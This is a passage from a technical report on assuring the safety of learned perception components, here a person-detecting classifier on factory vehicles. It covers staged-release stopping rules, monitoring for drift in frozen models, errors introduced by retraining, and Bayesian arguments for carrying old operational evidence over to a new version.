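The driver's fifth version crashed less often than its second at every traffic level without the monitor, but more often with it, because the monitor was worse at preventing the crashes that remained. In the lightest traffic, the share of crashes it prevented fell from 76% to 57%. Multiplying the new driver's crash rate by the monitor's old failure rate would have underestimated the combined crash rate by 39%.

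The simulated car was far less safe than any real product, so these percentages do not apply to real vehicles. But the experiment shows that a better learned component can make the whole vehicle worse. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must assess the two parts together after every change to the learned one.

The earlier calculation for a complex channel backed by a very simple one avoids this problem. If the simple channel has no faults, it does not matter which situations make the complex one fail. The factory could use that argument for a scanner with very simple software, but only if its assessor can justify a high probability that the scanner has no faults that matter there.

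### Stopping rules

The operator should write down the conditions for ending, halting and extending each stage before it starts. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes the rule for field tests of driving functions in ISO 21448, the standard on hazards caused by inadequate functions rather than faults. The tester uses the zero-failure rule to set the distance in advance, and the test fails if one hazardous event occurs before the end. At 95% classical confidence, the equivalent for the factory is 30,000 demands without a failure.

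A shorter stage needs further rules, and the factory's might look like this:

| What to fix in advance | The factory's rule for stage 1 |
|---|---|
| Length | 1,000 recorded demands, however long they take |
| What counts as a miss | The written labelling rule for the log |
| What halts the stage | One missed stop, or any contact with a person |
| What permits expansion | No misses, a successful audit with planted misses, and no false assumption found in the assurance case |
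| What happens after a change | A new version starts again with 20 vehicles, unless the assessor accepts an argument for keeping earlier evidence |

Halting at the first miss would stop a classifier that exactly meets its target about 10% of the time, and one ten times worse 63% of the time. Waiting for a second miss would reduce those figures to 0.5% and 26%. The first rule is better for an early stage, when a needless halt does little harm and the operator knows least about the classifier. A single miss should lead to an investigation rather than automatic rejection, although it raises the odds that the classifier is ten times worse than its target, rather than on target, to about four times what they were before the stage.

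Practice varies on who decides when to expand a release. Waymo (2025) uses twelve criteria to judge whether its system is ready, and says that the industry has no consensus on how companies should show readiness. In another presentation, Koopman (2023) includes stakeholders in both choosing the criteria and making the decision. In the factory, anyone on the floor should be able to halt the vehicles, but an assessor who gains nothing from an early release should decide whether to expand their use. The workers who share the aisles with the vehicles should have a say in the rules.

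Fixing the rules in advance matters because checking the data repeatedly inflates the stated classical confidence. In the earlier calculation, continuing to 47,400 demands after one miss lowered the factory's actual confidence from 95% to about 92%. Adding checks at 63,000 demands (allowing up to two misses) and 77,500 demands (allowing up to three) lowers it to about 89%.

Restarting the count after every miss is much worse. If the operator changes nothing before each restart, a classifier exactly at the limit is certain to produce 30,000 clean demands in a row eventually. On average this would take about 191,000 demands, or less than two years with the full fleet. Even if engineers repair a fault before restarting, the operator should report the abandoned runs along with the clean one.

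A Bayesian assessor can check the record as often as they like, because the calculation depends on what happened and not on when they planned to stop. This holds only if the assessor counts every demand and keeps the starting belief, P, unchanged. Raising P from 0.8 to 0.9 after a disappointing month inflates confidence, as an unplanned extra look does in a frequentist test.

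## Checking that the evidence still holds as conditions change

By the time all 500 vehicles are running, the factory's operator has a record that supports a claim about reliability under the conditions of past months. The claim is useful only while those conditions last. Drift, a change over time in a component's inputs or in the right answers to them, can raise a network's miss rate even if its parameters never change.

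### How an unchanged component becomes less reliable

The simplest cause of a change in a frozen classifier's miss rate is a change in the mix of situations it encounters, such as a new night shift that brings more people crouching in dim light. Suppose these people rise from 1 in 200 encounters to 1 in 40, and the classifier misses 1 in 100 of them but only 1 in 20,000 of everyone else. The overall miss rate then triples, from about 1 to about 3 in 10,000.

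Cameras change too. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) lists ageing electronics and parts loosened by vibration among the causes of poorer images in cars. But slow ageing may matter less than sudden faults. In *VALISENS*, Wan, Keen and colleagues (2025) aged car cameras rapidly by repeatedly heating and cooling them. In initial tests they found no significant gradual loss of sharpness or calibration, so they designed their monitoring to look for dirt, ice, fogging and faults in the image sensor.

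The software between the sensor and the network may also change. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covers 498 breast-screening X-ray systems in Britain and reports a range of image-processing versions and settings, as well as changes in software versions over time. The audit did not measure the effect on AI, but a network that reads these images receives different inputs after such a change.

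People adapt to a system as well. Workers who learn that the vehicles always stop may start stepping out closer to them, which leaves the classifier less time to detect the workers.

Sometimes the correct output for the same input changes. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* gives the example of new treatment guidelines that alter how patients' data relate to their outcomes. Similarly, the factory might decide that vehicles must also stop for people standing beside the path. An image that used to require "continue" would then require "stop", and the frozen classifier would get it wrong every time.

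### What studies of frozen models have measured

The best recent measurements come from hospitals, which usually find out eventually whether a prediction was right. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical prediction systems in one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months while nobody changed their parameters or thresholds. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, ran five years of past records from a children's hospital in Perth through a model that predicts which patients will need to be admitted.

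Kelly, Wilson and colleagues ran Google's mammography system silently on 9,266 cases in London in 2023, with an initial threshold based on 2016 data (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026). Rozova, Chen and colleagues tested a fixed self-harm detector on 329,655 emergency department notes from the four years after its training data (*Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection*, 2026).

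All four studies report a score for how well the model separates positive cases from negative ones, where 1 is perfect. Rozova and colleagues use a different version of the score from the others, so only the changes within each row are comparable.

| Study | Score at the start | Later score | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kopanitsa, four systems | 0.80 to 0.86 | 0.75 to 0.82 | Predicted risks became less accurate in all four |
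| Williams and colleagues | 0.852 in 2019 | 0.799 in 2024 | Average error in daily bed forecasts rose from 2.7 to 10.6 beds |
| Kelly and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 | The AI flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women at two services, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader |
| Rozova and colleagues | 0.84 | 0.84 | The score was 0.78 at a different hospital |

A steady ranking score can hide a serious change. Google's system still ranked cancers above healthy cases as well as before, but at the old threshold it flagged far too many women, and the researchers had to change the threshold after about two weeks. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* describes a similar result for a model trained on data from 2016 and 2017 and then frozen. Its ranking score averaged slightly higher over the next six years than in training, yet its bed forecasts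 were off by an average of 7.4 beds a day. The factory's vehicles also act on a fixed threshold, so the operator should track misses and needless stops at that threshold instead of a ranking score.

Kopanitsa's comparison partly reflects the difference between a validation dataset and real use, rather than ageing. But all four scores also fell by 0.01 to 0.04 between the first six months of use and the later period. The Perth losses coincided with a sudden event, the spread of COVID-19 in Western Australia from January 2022. The inputs changed markedly from that month, and the model then increasingly underestimated admissions.

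Other models have degraded slowly. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a model trained on Hong Kong data from 2008 scored 0.85 on patients from 2018, compared with 0.88 for one trained on data from 2017. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) reports that one model's performance on a benchmark of satellite images taken over many years stayed acceptable for about five years on average.

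How much a model's performance declines over time also depends on how it was trained. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) compares ways of training models to predict suicide risk. After eight years, scores had fallen by more than 17% with two of the methods and by 5% to 8% with two others. The method with the smallest decline also produced the weakest models initially, so a small decline doesn't by itself make a model a good choice.

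In an older study, Vela and colleagues found that performance declined over time in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset. *High Time for Pathology AI* cautions that this figure does not estimate how many tools in a particular field will get worse, and it describes decline as a risk rather than a certainty.

Driving has produced less evidence of this kind. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* that developers release new versions often and that each version is driven in different traffic. A change in the failure rate may therefore come from the software, the traffic or both.

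The factory has to measure its own drift, because none of these studies gives a rate of decline that it could use. The studies cover different tasks, and the losses depended on local events.

### A monitoring plan

The factory's plan could have four parts:

| What to monitor | Factory measure | How often | What starts an investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of situations | Encounters by place, shift, lighting and posture | Weekly | A count well outside its range in the service record |
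| Equipment | Dirt, blur, dropped images, and delay between image and decision | Every shift | Any value the service record does not cover |
| Labelled errors | Missed stops, late stops and needless stops | Monthly | A limit fixed in advance |
| Safety claims | One indicator for each important assumption in the assurance case | Depends on the claim | The indicator crosses its threshold |

The operator can start by counting how often each situation occurs in the old and new periods. Lu and colleagues offer a method for finding differences that those counts don't cover. They compress each driving scene into a short list of numbers, then train a second classifier to tell whether a scene came from the old period or the new one. If the periods are alike, the classifier will be right about half the time. If it does better, they look for the kinds of scene that have become more or less common and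 reweight the old results to match the new mix.

Equipment checks can be very basic. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology algorithms, partly by counting how often each one runs. Two of the counts fell to zero, one of them because staff had renamed a type of scan and the software that distributes images no longer recognised it. The clinic also sends an alert when images arrive from a new scanner model. The factory normally logs about 270 encounters a day, so a day with none probably means the recording has failed.

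Kopanitsa found that worsening predictions were more closely associated with missing inputs and late data than with changes in patients' demographics. These signals are available immediately, whereas for one of the systems the correct diagnosis took two to eight weeks to arrive.

Labelling errors requires reviewing either every encounter or a random sample of them. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that an AI has reported as normal, because people report too few incidents for those reports to be enough. Kopanitsa adds that a system can affect its own labels. If a warning leads to early treatment and the patient stays well, the warning may look like a false alarm. The factory avoids this by labelling whether a person was in the path, regardless of whether anyone was hurt.

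In UL 4600, a safety performance indicator is an indicator with a threshold that is tied to a claim. The factory assumes that the laser scanner detects anyone the classifier misses. The indicator for this assumption could be the number of encounters in which neither had reacted by the time the vehicle was two metres from the person. Even one such encounter would contradict the assumption.

### Why input alarms come sooner

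If the miss rate rises from 1 to 3 in 10,000, the expected number of missed stops rises from 10 a year to 30. The operator could set a test that raises an alarm when the number of misses in a period reaches a limit:

| Length of test | Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm at 1 in 10,000 | Chance of an alarm at 3 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 demands (1 month) | 3 misses | 5% | 46% |
| 30,000 demands (3.6 months) | 7 misses | 3% | 79% |
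| 39,500 demands (4.7 months) | 8 misses | 5% | 90% |
| 100,000 demands (1 year) | 16 misses | 5% | 99.8% |

Reaching a 90% chance of detecting the change therefore takes 4.7 months, during which the vehicles would miss about 12 people. Repeating the one-month test would detect it sooner, after just over two months on average, but would produce a false alarm about every year and a half. If staff notice only half of the misses, reaching the 90% chance takes more than nine months.

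The wait depends mainly on how common the counted event is. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detection, the number of demands needed is roughly:

n ≈ (1.64 + 1.28√r)² / [(r − 1)² p]

Here p is the event's usual frequency and r is the factor by which it rises. For missed stops, p is 1 in 10,000 and r is 3, which gives about 37,000 demands, close to the exact figure in the table. For people crouching in dim light, p is 1 in 200 and r is 5, which gives about 250. The exact figure is about 270, or one day of operation.

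A daily test with a 5% false alarm rate would give a false alarm about every three weeks, which the factory would not want. It could instead count the people who crouch in dim light each week. That number is about 10 in a normal week and would be about 48 with the new night shift. An alarm set at 20 a week would almost certainly go off in the first week of the new shift, and would go off by mistake only about once in nine years.

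If reviewers checked only 10% of encounters, they would need about four years to label 39,500. They could instead count something more common, such as late stops, and raise an alarm when a month's sample contains at least nine. If late stops normally occur in 1 encounter in 200 and their rate also triples, the 10% sample has an 88% chance of raising the alarm in one month. The chance of a false alarm in a month at the normal rate is 3%. But the operator has to check that late stops and missed stops rise together.

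### What drift detectors cannot show

An input alarm means that the inputs have changed, which may not affect the miss rate. *Research on real-time detection of radiotherapy setup errors* describes a model whose anomaly scores drifted slightly upwards over four successive groups of scans, but which detected errors as well as before. Repainting the factory's walls could similarly set off an alarm without affecting the miss rate.

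False alarms also become more frequent as the operator monitors more counts. With 50 independent counts and a 5% false alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one alarm in any given period is 92%, even if nothing has changed. Staff who investigate a false alarm every week will probably start ignoring alarms.

Missing a change that makes a model less accurate is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) describes a frozen model that predicts which customers will leave a mobile operator. In its second period of use, the share of its predictions that were correct fell sharply, and the indicators of changed or missing inputs did not explain the drop. An input detector would also miss a new rule about when vehicles should stop, because the images stay the same.

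Camera checks have similar gaps. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) compares a camera-health score with an object detector's accuracy. In seven kinds of image degradation, the score gave a warning before the detector became unacceptably poor, with the shortest warning time for motion blur. But when the lens was partly covered, the score correlated only weakly with the detector's accuracy.

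When the target is strict, a detector's failure to find a change proves very little. In Lu and colleagues' method, the difference between two periods is at least twice the amount by which the second classifier's accuracy exceeds 50%. In one of their artificial tests, that classifier was right 53.1% of the time, so at least 6% of the probability had moved from some kinds of scene to others. A shift of that size could add anywhere from no misses to 6 per 100 demands. To rule out an increase of 1 in 10,000 this way, the factory would have to show that no classifier could exceed 50.005% accuracy, which would take hundreds of millions of examples.

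Reweighting the old results works only if the old period contains every kind of scene found in the new one, and if the component fails equally often on scenes that look alike after compression. The factory should therefore treat input monitoring as a prompt to collect labels, and never as evidence that the miss rate is unchanged.

### Updating confidence while the component runs

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, propose a way to link such indicators to the assurance case automatically. Their example is a network that detects traffic cones in simulated roadworks. The method divides confidence in each claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. For r favourable observations and s unfavourable ones, these are:

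belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

In tests before deployment, the network detected 2,334 cones and missed 106. This gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001, to which the researchers add some uncertainty for doubts about the dataset. The updates then work as follows:

1. For each image, a monitor calculates the share of nearby cones that the network missed. A share of half or more is a violation.
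2. After ten images, it converts the numbers of violations and acceptable images into a new set of values. Ten acceptable images give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17.
3. It merges these values with the existing ones for the claim. More observations reduce the uncertainty.
4. If there were violations, it also moves some of the belief to disbelief as a penalty.

Herd and Heinemann deliberately depart from Bayesian updating so that confidence falls at once after a violation and recovers slowly. They consider a violation an urgent signal and a period without violations only weak evidence. They suggest that operators add supervision or restrictions after a sustained fall in confidence, and that regulators review periodic summaries.

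The method is promising as an alarm, but its belief values do not measure confidence in a failure rate. With enough test data, a network that detects 95.7% of cones gets a belief of about 0.957, whether the safety requirement is 90% or 99.99%. The monitor also counts an image with no cones as acceptable, so hours of empty aisles in the factory would raise confidence in the classifier even though no demands occurred.

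The simulation supplied the right answers, which a real vehicle doesn't have. Herd and Heinemann acknowledge that the thresholds may need extensive tuning. They also assume that successive groups of images are independent, which is doubtful when the same cones stay in view. The factory could use the method to decide when to investigate, but still base its claim of 1 in 10,000 on its count of demands and misses.

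### Responding when nobody can correct the component

Suppose the weekly count shows the change caused by the night shift. If the classifier's parameters are stored in read-only memory, nobody can repair the classifier on the vehicle, but the operator can change how the vehicles use it or remove it.

| Response | Factory example | Main drawback | Effect on the service record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the operating domain | Ban vehicles from dim storage aisles at night | Depends on people and routes obeying the ban | Still relevant to the remaining conditions |
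| Add an outside check | Fit a second scanner near the floor | May fail in the same situations as the classifier | The classifier's record stands, but the combination is new |
| Rely less on the output | Drive slowly wherever the light is poor | Slower deliveries | Weaker, because speed changes the images and the encounters |
| Replace the unit | Recall the vehicles and fit a retrained network | May introduce new faults | The new version has no service record of its own |
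| Withdraw the unit | Move goods with manually driven trucks | The trucks have risks of their own | Stops growing |

Narrowing the domain is usually the quickest response. If a ban removed 90% of the encounters with people crouching in dim light, the miss rate would fall from 3 in 10,000 to about 1 in 13,000. Brighter lamps could have the same effect without closing any aisles. But as with the loading bay, if the new boundary were drawn around misses already in the log, a new count would be needed.

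An outside check is better when people cannot easily avoid the dangerous situation. In a set of templates for assurance cases, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe a monitor with three guards that check the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. In the factory, these could be a light meter, a detector for camera faults, and a scanner that stops the vehicle. The light meter is attractive because it is simple and detects the lighting that causes the misses, even before the classifier fails.

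The operator may also be able to change the threshold if it is stored outside the read-only unit. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) reports that an AI flagged nearly a third fewer mammograms when each type of scanner had its own threshold. With a more sensitive threshold, the vehicles in the factory would still detect every person they would have detected in the same image with the old one, but they would make more needless stops and have a new configuration.

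Withdrawing a component requires a safe way to stop, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that an immediate stop can be dangerous when a robot is balancing or carrying a load. Withdrawal is easier when something else can do the job. The Mayo Clinic, for example, retired one of its two silent algorithms after finding that another model was already available.

*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting warning and stop thresholds in advance, and considering retraining only after investigating the cause. The factory could slow its vehicles on the day of an alarm, since that is cheap and easy to reverse, then take a week to find out whether the classifier is really missing more people.

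### Leaving a known fault or losing the evidence

Replacing the unit means losing a record that took months to build, but drift may already have made much of that record irrelevant. The factory's old demands supported a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 when few people were crouching in the dark. They don't support that rate on the new night shift, so the old record is not a good reason to keep the unit.

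The risk to people matters more than the size of the record. A replacement would need the usual 30,000 clean demands to support the target. Over that many demands, the old unit would miss about nine people if the operator took no other precautions, while a replacement that exactly met the target would miss three.

The replacement might also be worse. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it misses 1 person in 10,000 and a 10% chance that retraining went wrong and it misses 20 in 10,000. Its expected miss rate is then 2.9 in 10,000, almost the same as the old unit's 3. Installing it everywhere at once would risk a much higher miss rate with no clear benefit.

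A staged release reduces the risk from the new version. If that version first handles a total of 1,000 demands in 20 vehicles without a miss, the probability that it is the bad version falls from 10% to less than 2%, and its expected miss rate falls to about 1.3 in 10,000. During this stage, the other 480 vehicles can keep the old version and stay out of the dim aisles.

The case for replacing the unit is weaker when the fault is rare, as the earlier one with reflective panels might be. If the panels appear in 1 encounter in 1,000,000, the fault would cause about one missed stop in ten years. If the old unit otherwise misses 1 person in 10,000, even a replacement that had passed its first stage would have a higher expected miss rate than the old unit. The operator should keep the old unit and ban the panels from the aisles.

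People can take precautions against a known fault, but not against one that retraining has just introduced. This is a reason to keep the old unit when the precaution is simple and reliable, such as a locked gate or a light meter that slows the vehicle. It is a weak reason when safety depends on hundreds of workers remembering a rule on every shift.

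## Carrying old evidence over to a new version or setting

Suppose the factory's supplier retrains the classifier to detect people carrying reflective panels. The old version has handled 75,000 demands without a missed stop, and the new one has handled none. The operator has to decide how much of the old record, if any, counts as evidence of the new version's reliability.

### Restarting the count or keeping it

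Daniels and Tudor take the strict position that any software change restarts the trial from zero unless someone can justify keeping the earlier data. They compare this with how engineers stress-test airframes. Restarting avoids crediting a new version with another version's successes, but a supplier who releases every two months would never collect the factory's 30,000 demands on any version.

Some developers instead treat all their releases as one product with one continuous record. After 1,000 clean demands on the new version, the factory would then have 76,000 in a row, enough to claim a miss rate below 1 in 25,000 with 95% classical confidence. But a new version that misses 1 person in 1,000 has a 37% chance of completing those 1,000 demands without a miss, and the 75,000 earlier demands would then hide the problem.

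The best argument for a continuous record comes from Zhao and colleagues. If conventional safety subsystems catch nearly all the learned part's errors, the whole vehicle's failure rate may stay roughly constant when the learned part changes. They call this a first approximation, because a new version also changes which errors the subsystems have to catch. In Terrosi and colleagues' simulated car, this effect was large enough that improving the driver made the vehicle as a whole worse. The argument also applies only to the whole vehicle, so it does not justify a supplier pooling records of the classifier alone.

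Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, also object to the strict rule. They accept that a small change can ruin a system's reliability, but point out that this is rare. The old record is therefore still relevant, but less so, and it is hard to work out how much less.

### What retraining can change

Engineers can usually trace which functions a changed line of code affects. Retraining a network can change its output for any image, because most of its parameters help to process every image. Adjusting them to raise the score of a person behind a panel they are carrying also shifts the scores of people who carry nothing. Most of those shifts are harmless, but some push a score across the threshold.

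Suppose the supplier tests both versions on 1,000,000 images, each with a person in the vehicle's path. The old version misses 100 people and the new one misses 60:

| | New version detects the person | New version misses the person |
|---|---|---|
| Old version detects the person | 999,870 | 30 |
| Old version misses the person | 70 | 30 |

The new version corrects 70 of the old errors and introduces 30 new ones. If the two versions were equally good and the images are independent, a split at least this favourable to the new version among the 100 changed results would occur only about once in 25,000 tests. So the new version is almost certainly better on this mix of images.

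The new version may still be worse in the factory. This could happen if all 30 new errors involved people in orange jackets, who appear in 10,000 of the test images, and the old version missed none of these people. If one worker in ten wears such a jacket, the old version would miss about 91 people per million in service and the new one about 327. The supplier needs to know which kinds of images produce the new errors, as well as how many errors there are.

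### Research on newly introduced errors

Researchers call such an error a negative flip, meaning an input that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the number of test inputs or, in some papers, by the number the old version got right. Both definitions give about 30 in a million for the factory's test.

As with Rane's converted networks, the average error rate does not show how many errors are new. In the factory's test, misses fell from 100 to 60, but anywhere from 0 to 60 of the remaining misses could be new.

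*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) traces research on negative flips to work on "predictive churn" in 2016. Yan and colleagues formally defined negative flips in 2021. They also proposed training the new model to imitate the old one's outputs wherever the old one was right, a form of distillation. Other researchers average the outputs of several models, which makes the results more stable but multiplies the computation required. A later method distils such a group into a single model.

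Ricci and colleagues tested their own method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with an update that also added new categories. Ordinary retraining turned 9.15% of results on the original categories from right to wrong, and their method reduced this to 6.02%. The model retrained with their method had an error rate of 25.46% on those categories, against 25.55% for the old model, yet on roughly 12% of images one model was right and the other wrong, with about half in each direction. Adding categories makes these flips more likely, so a person detector that keeps the same task may do better, but it would have to do far better to meet the factory's limit of 1 miss in 10,000.

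Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive releases of openly available language models to test whether any signal could predict which correct answers an update would break. On one programming benchmark, the old versions had solved 43 to 125 of the compared problems, depending on the model, and each update broke 10 to 17 of those solutions. The new model's confidence was the best warning sign on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and programming, comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same text helped more often. No signal worked best for every task and update, and the broken answers were not simply the ones that had been hardest for the old model.

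Developers can also limit negative flips during training. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes one such method, which starts from a strict limit, possibly zero, and then relaxes it into one term of the training objective. This reduces negative flips but doesn't guarantee that none will occur. A safety engineer should therefore expect a retrained network to make some new errors and plan to look for them.

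### The no-worse-than claim

Between discarding the old record and keeping all of it, an assessor can state a probability that the new version fails no more often than the old one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, gave this claim a formal meaning, which regulators' informal ideas of equivalence had lacked. Let β be the assessor's probability that the claim is true:

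P(new failure probability ≤ old failure probability) = β

The claim that the new version is no worse than the old one is weak by itself. Suppose the assessor knows that the old classifier misses 1 person in 10,000 and is 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Those beliefs leave a 10% chance that the new one is worse, with no limit on how much worse. In the worst case, there is a 10% chance that it misses everybody, so its expected miss rate is about 1 in 10.

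Even an assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one cannot reuse the old version's probability distribution as a prior for the new one. Suppose the old version was equally likely to miss nobody or 1 person in 1,000. The new version is definitely no worse, and is equally likely to miss nobody or 1 person in 10,000. After 10,000 clean demands, an assessor using the old distribution would calculate an expected miss rate of about 4.5 in 100 million. The correct figure is about 2.7 in 100,000, roughly 600 times higher, because the new version's smaller fault, though less dangerous, is more likely to go undetected in testing.

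Salako and colleagues combine β with the beliefs used earlier in conservative Bayesian inference (CBI): a target p, a stricter goal ε and a probability θ that a version meets that goal. If θ applies to both versions and β > θ > 0.5, the worst case has four possibilities. The last column uses θ = 0.8 and β = 0.9.

| Old version | New version | Prior probability | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just meets the goal | Just meets the goal | β + θ − 1 | 0.7 |
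| Just misses the target | Just misses the target | β − θ | 0.1 |
| Never fails | Just misses the target | 1 − β | 0.1 |
| Always fails | Just meets the goal | 1 − β | 0.1 |

One clean demand on the old version eliminates the last row. After m clean demands on the old version and n on the new one, Bayes' theorem gives the worst-case odds that the new version meets its target:

odds = (β + θ − 1)(1 − ε)ᵐ / [(1 − β) + (β − θ)(1 − p)ᵐ] × [(1 − ε) / (1 − p)]ⁿ

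With no old record, the odds are θ / (1 − θ) multiplied by the same final factor. The old record changes only the starting odds, so it has the same effect as a fixed number of failure-free demands on the new version.

A little doubt about whether the new version is at least as safe as the old one can greatly increase the evidence needed from the new version. Zhao and colleagues considered a driverless car whose old version had driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for their assessor to accept that it was as safe as human drivers. An assessor who was certain that the new version was no worse could accept the new version immediately. One who was 99% sure would need about 19 million more miles from the new version, and one who was 80% sure would need about 170 million. In that example the assessor had no separate belief about how good the new version was.

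### A fixed vehicle in a new season

The same reasoning applies when the component stays the same and its surroundings change. In August 2026, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues studied a hypothetical vehicle that moves from winter to summer driving in one city with its software unchanged. Difficult scenarios, such as rain in poor light, make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. The researchers use this difference to motivate a 90% belief that the vehicle is no worse in summer, although the 90% does not follow from these percentages. They also assume an 80% probability, for each season, that the vehicle fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios. They want to support the claim that its failure probability in summer is at most 1 in 1,000.

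They report that 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace about 120 clean summer ones. They omit the proof for brevity and refer readers to similar proofs in earlier papers. The four possibilities in the table above satisfy every constraint in the study, so they provide a check:

| Clean winter scenarios | Clean summer scenarios | Published worst-case confidence | Confidence from the formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
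| 0 | 200 | 84.4% | 82.7% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 89.9% | 84.7% |

The first row needs only the one-setting formula, because there is no winter record to carry over. Both published figures are too high to be worst cases, since an assessor could hold all the stated beliefs and still reach a lower figure. Without the proof, readers cannot tell whether the gap comes from an unstated assumption or a mistake.

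The exchange rate matches the formula more closely. The formula makes 1,000 winter scenarios worth about 160 summer ones, so 120 is the right order of magnitude and slightly conservative. By either figure, the old evidence has lost more than four-fifths of its value, even though the assessor is 90% sure that the change did no harm.

### Why old evidence reaches a ceiling

A longer winter record does not keep adding confidence. With the study's beliefs, the formula gives:

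| Clean winter scenarios | Worth in clean summer scenarios | Confidence before any summer driving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80% |
| 500 | 40 | 80.6% |
| 1,000 | 160 | 82.2% |
| 2,200 | 260 | 83.5% |
| 5,000 | 60 | 80.8% |
| 10,000 | Less than nothing | 72% |

At first, the winter record makes it less likely that the vehicle is bad in both seasons. Once that possibility is almost ruled out, the main remaining concern is that the vehicle never fails in winter but does fail in summer. More clean winter driving makes this more likely, because a very long clean record is more probable for a vehicle that never fails in winter than for one that fails in 1 scenario in 10,000.

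Few engineers would accept that good news about winter should make them more worried about summer. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove the effect with a stronger belief, which they call unconditional improvement. The assessor must be as sure that the new situation is no worse when the old one was excellent as when it was poor. As the old clean record grows without limit, the worst-case confidence then approaches:

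confidence = β(1 − ε)ⁿ / [β(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − β)(1 − p)ⁿ]

This is the one-setting formula with β in place of θ. In the seasonal example, even an endless winter record would raise confidence before summer only to 90%, and would be worth about 900 summer scenarios. Confidence cannot go higher because winter driving provides no evidence about whether the comparison between the seasons is right.

The ceiling can still be useful. Suppose the factory's assessor thinks any given version of the classifier has a 50% chance of meeting the target of missing at most 1 person in 100,000, but is 90% sure that a particular change made it no worse. Without old evidence, the new version needs 32,700 clean demands for 95% Bayesian confidence that it meets the target. That number falls to about 8,300 if the old record is long enough and the improvement is unconditional. The 2022 paper gives only this limit, not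 a formula for a record of 75,000 demands, so the requirement for that record lies between the two figures.

Ordinary retraining rarely justifies the stronger belief, unconditional improvement. If the old version happened to be exceptionally good, retraining will probably produce a more typical one, so the new version is least likely to be "no worse" when the old record looks best. Unconditional improvement suits a change that adds protection and leaves the original component unchanged.

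*Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) combines evidence from earlier operation with a prior probability that the system has no faults. This approach helps a simple protection system more than a neural network.

### What could support the belief

An assessor might begin with the supplier's history, since β should reflect how often similar updates have made things worse. To show with 95% classical confidence that fewer than 1 update in 20 is harmful, the supplier would need a record of 59 updates, none of them harmful, with enough data on each to tell. Few suppliers have such a history, so most of the support for β has to come from evidence about the particular change.

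The most direct evidence comes from the replay method already described for comparing two builds of one network. With labels for the inputs on which the versions disagree, it gives the exact change in the miss rate:

new miss rate = old miss rate − rate of corrected misses + rate of new errors

In the supplier's test, this is 100 − 70 + 30 = 60 per million. People whom both versions miss do not affect the difference, so reviewers need to check only the inputs on which the versions disagree. *Re-estimation of software reliability after maintenance* proposes this shortcut for conventional software, using the older version as a relative standard of correctness. It also warns that reusing old test cases biases the estimate, because earlier test results influenced the changes. The panel images that prompted the retraining can show that the fix works, but not what the new version's miss rate is.

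The factory could run the new version on the recordings of its 75,000 encounters. If the new version missed nobody, that would support a miss rate below 1 in 25,000 with 95% classical confidence, for the situations in the recordings. This evidence would be about the new version itself, so it would not need β. It counts only if the supplier kept the recordings out of training and did not use them to choose between candidate versions. Encounters in which the old version stopped the vehicle before the new one had detected the person need the same cautious treatment as in silent running.

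Targeted tests cover situations that are rare in the recordings. If engineers stage 300 encounters with people crouching in dim light and the new version misses none, its miss rate there is below 1 in 100 with 95% classical confidence. If such encounters make up 0.5% of demands, misses in them add at most 1 per 20,000 demands overall, which is half the factory's allowance. Salako and colleagues describe a related argument for a whole test course. If difficult situations occur more often on the course than in service, and each type looks the same in both places, the component should fail no more often in service than on the course. This depends on the engineers correctly identifying the difficult situations.

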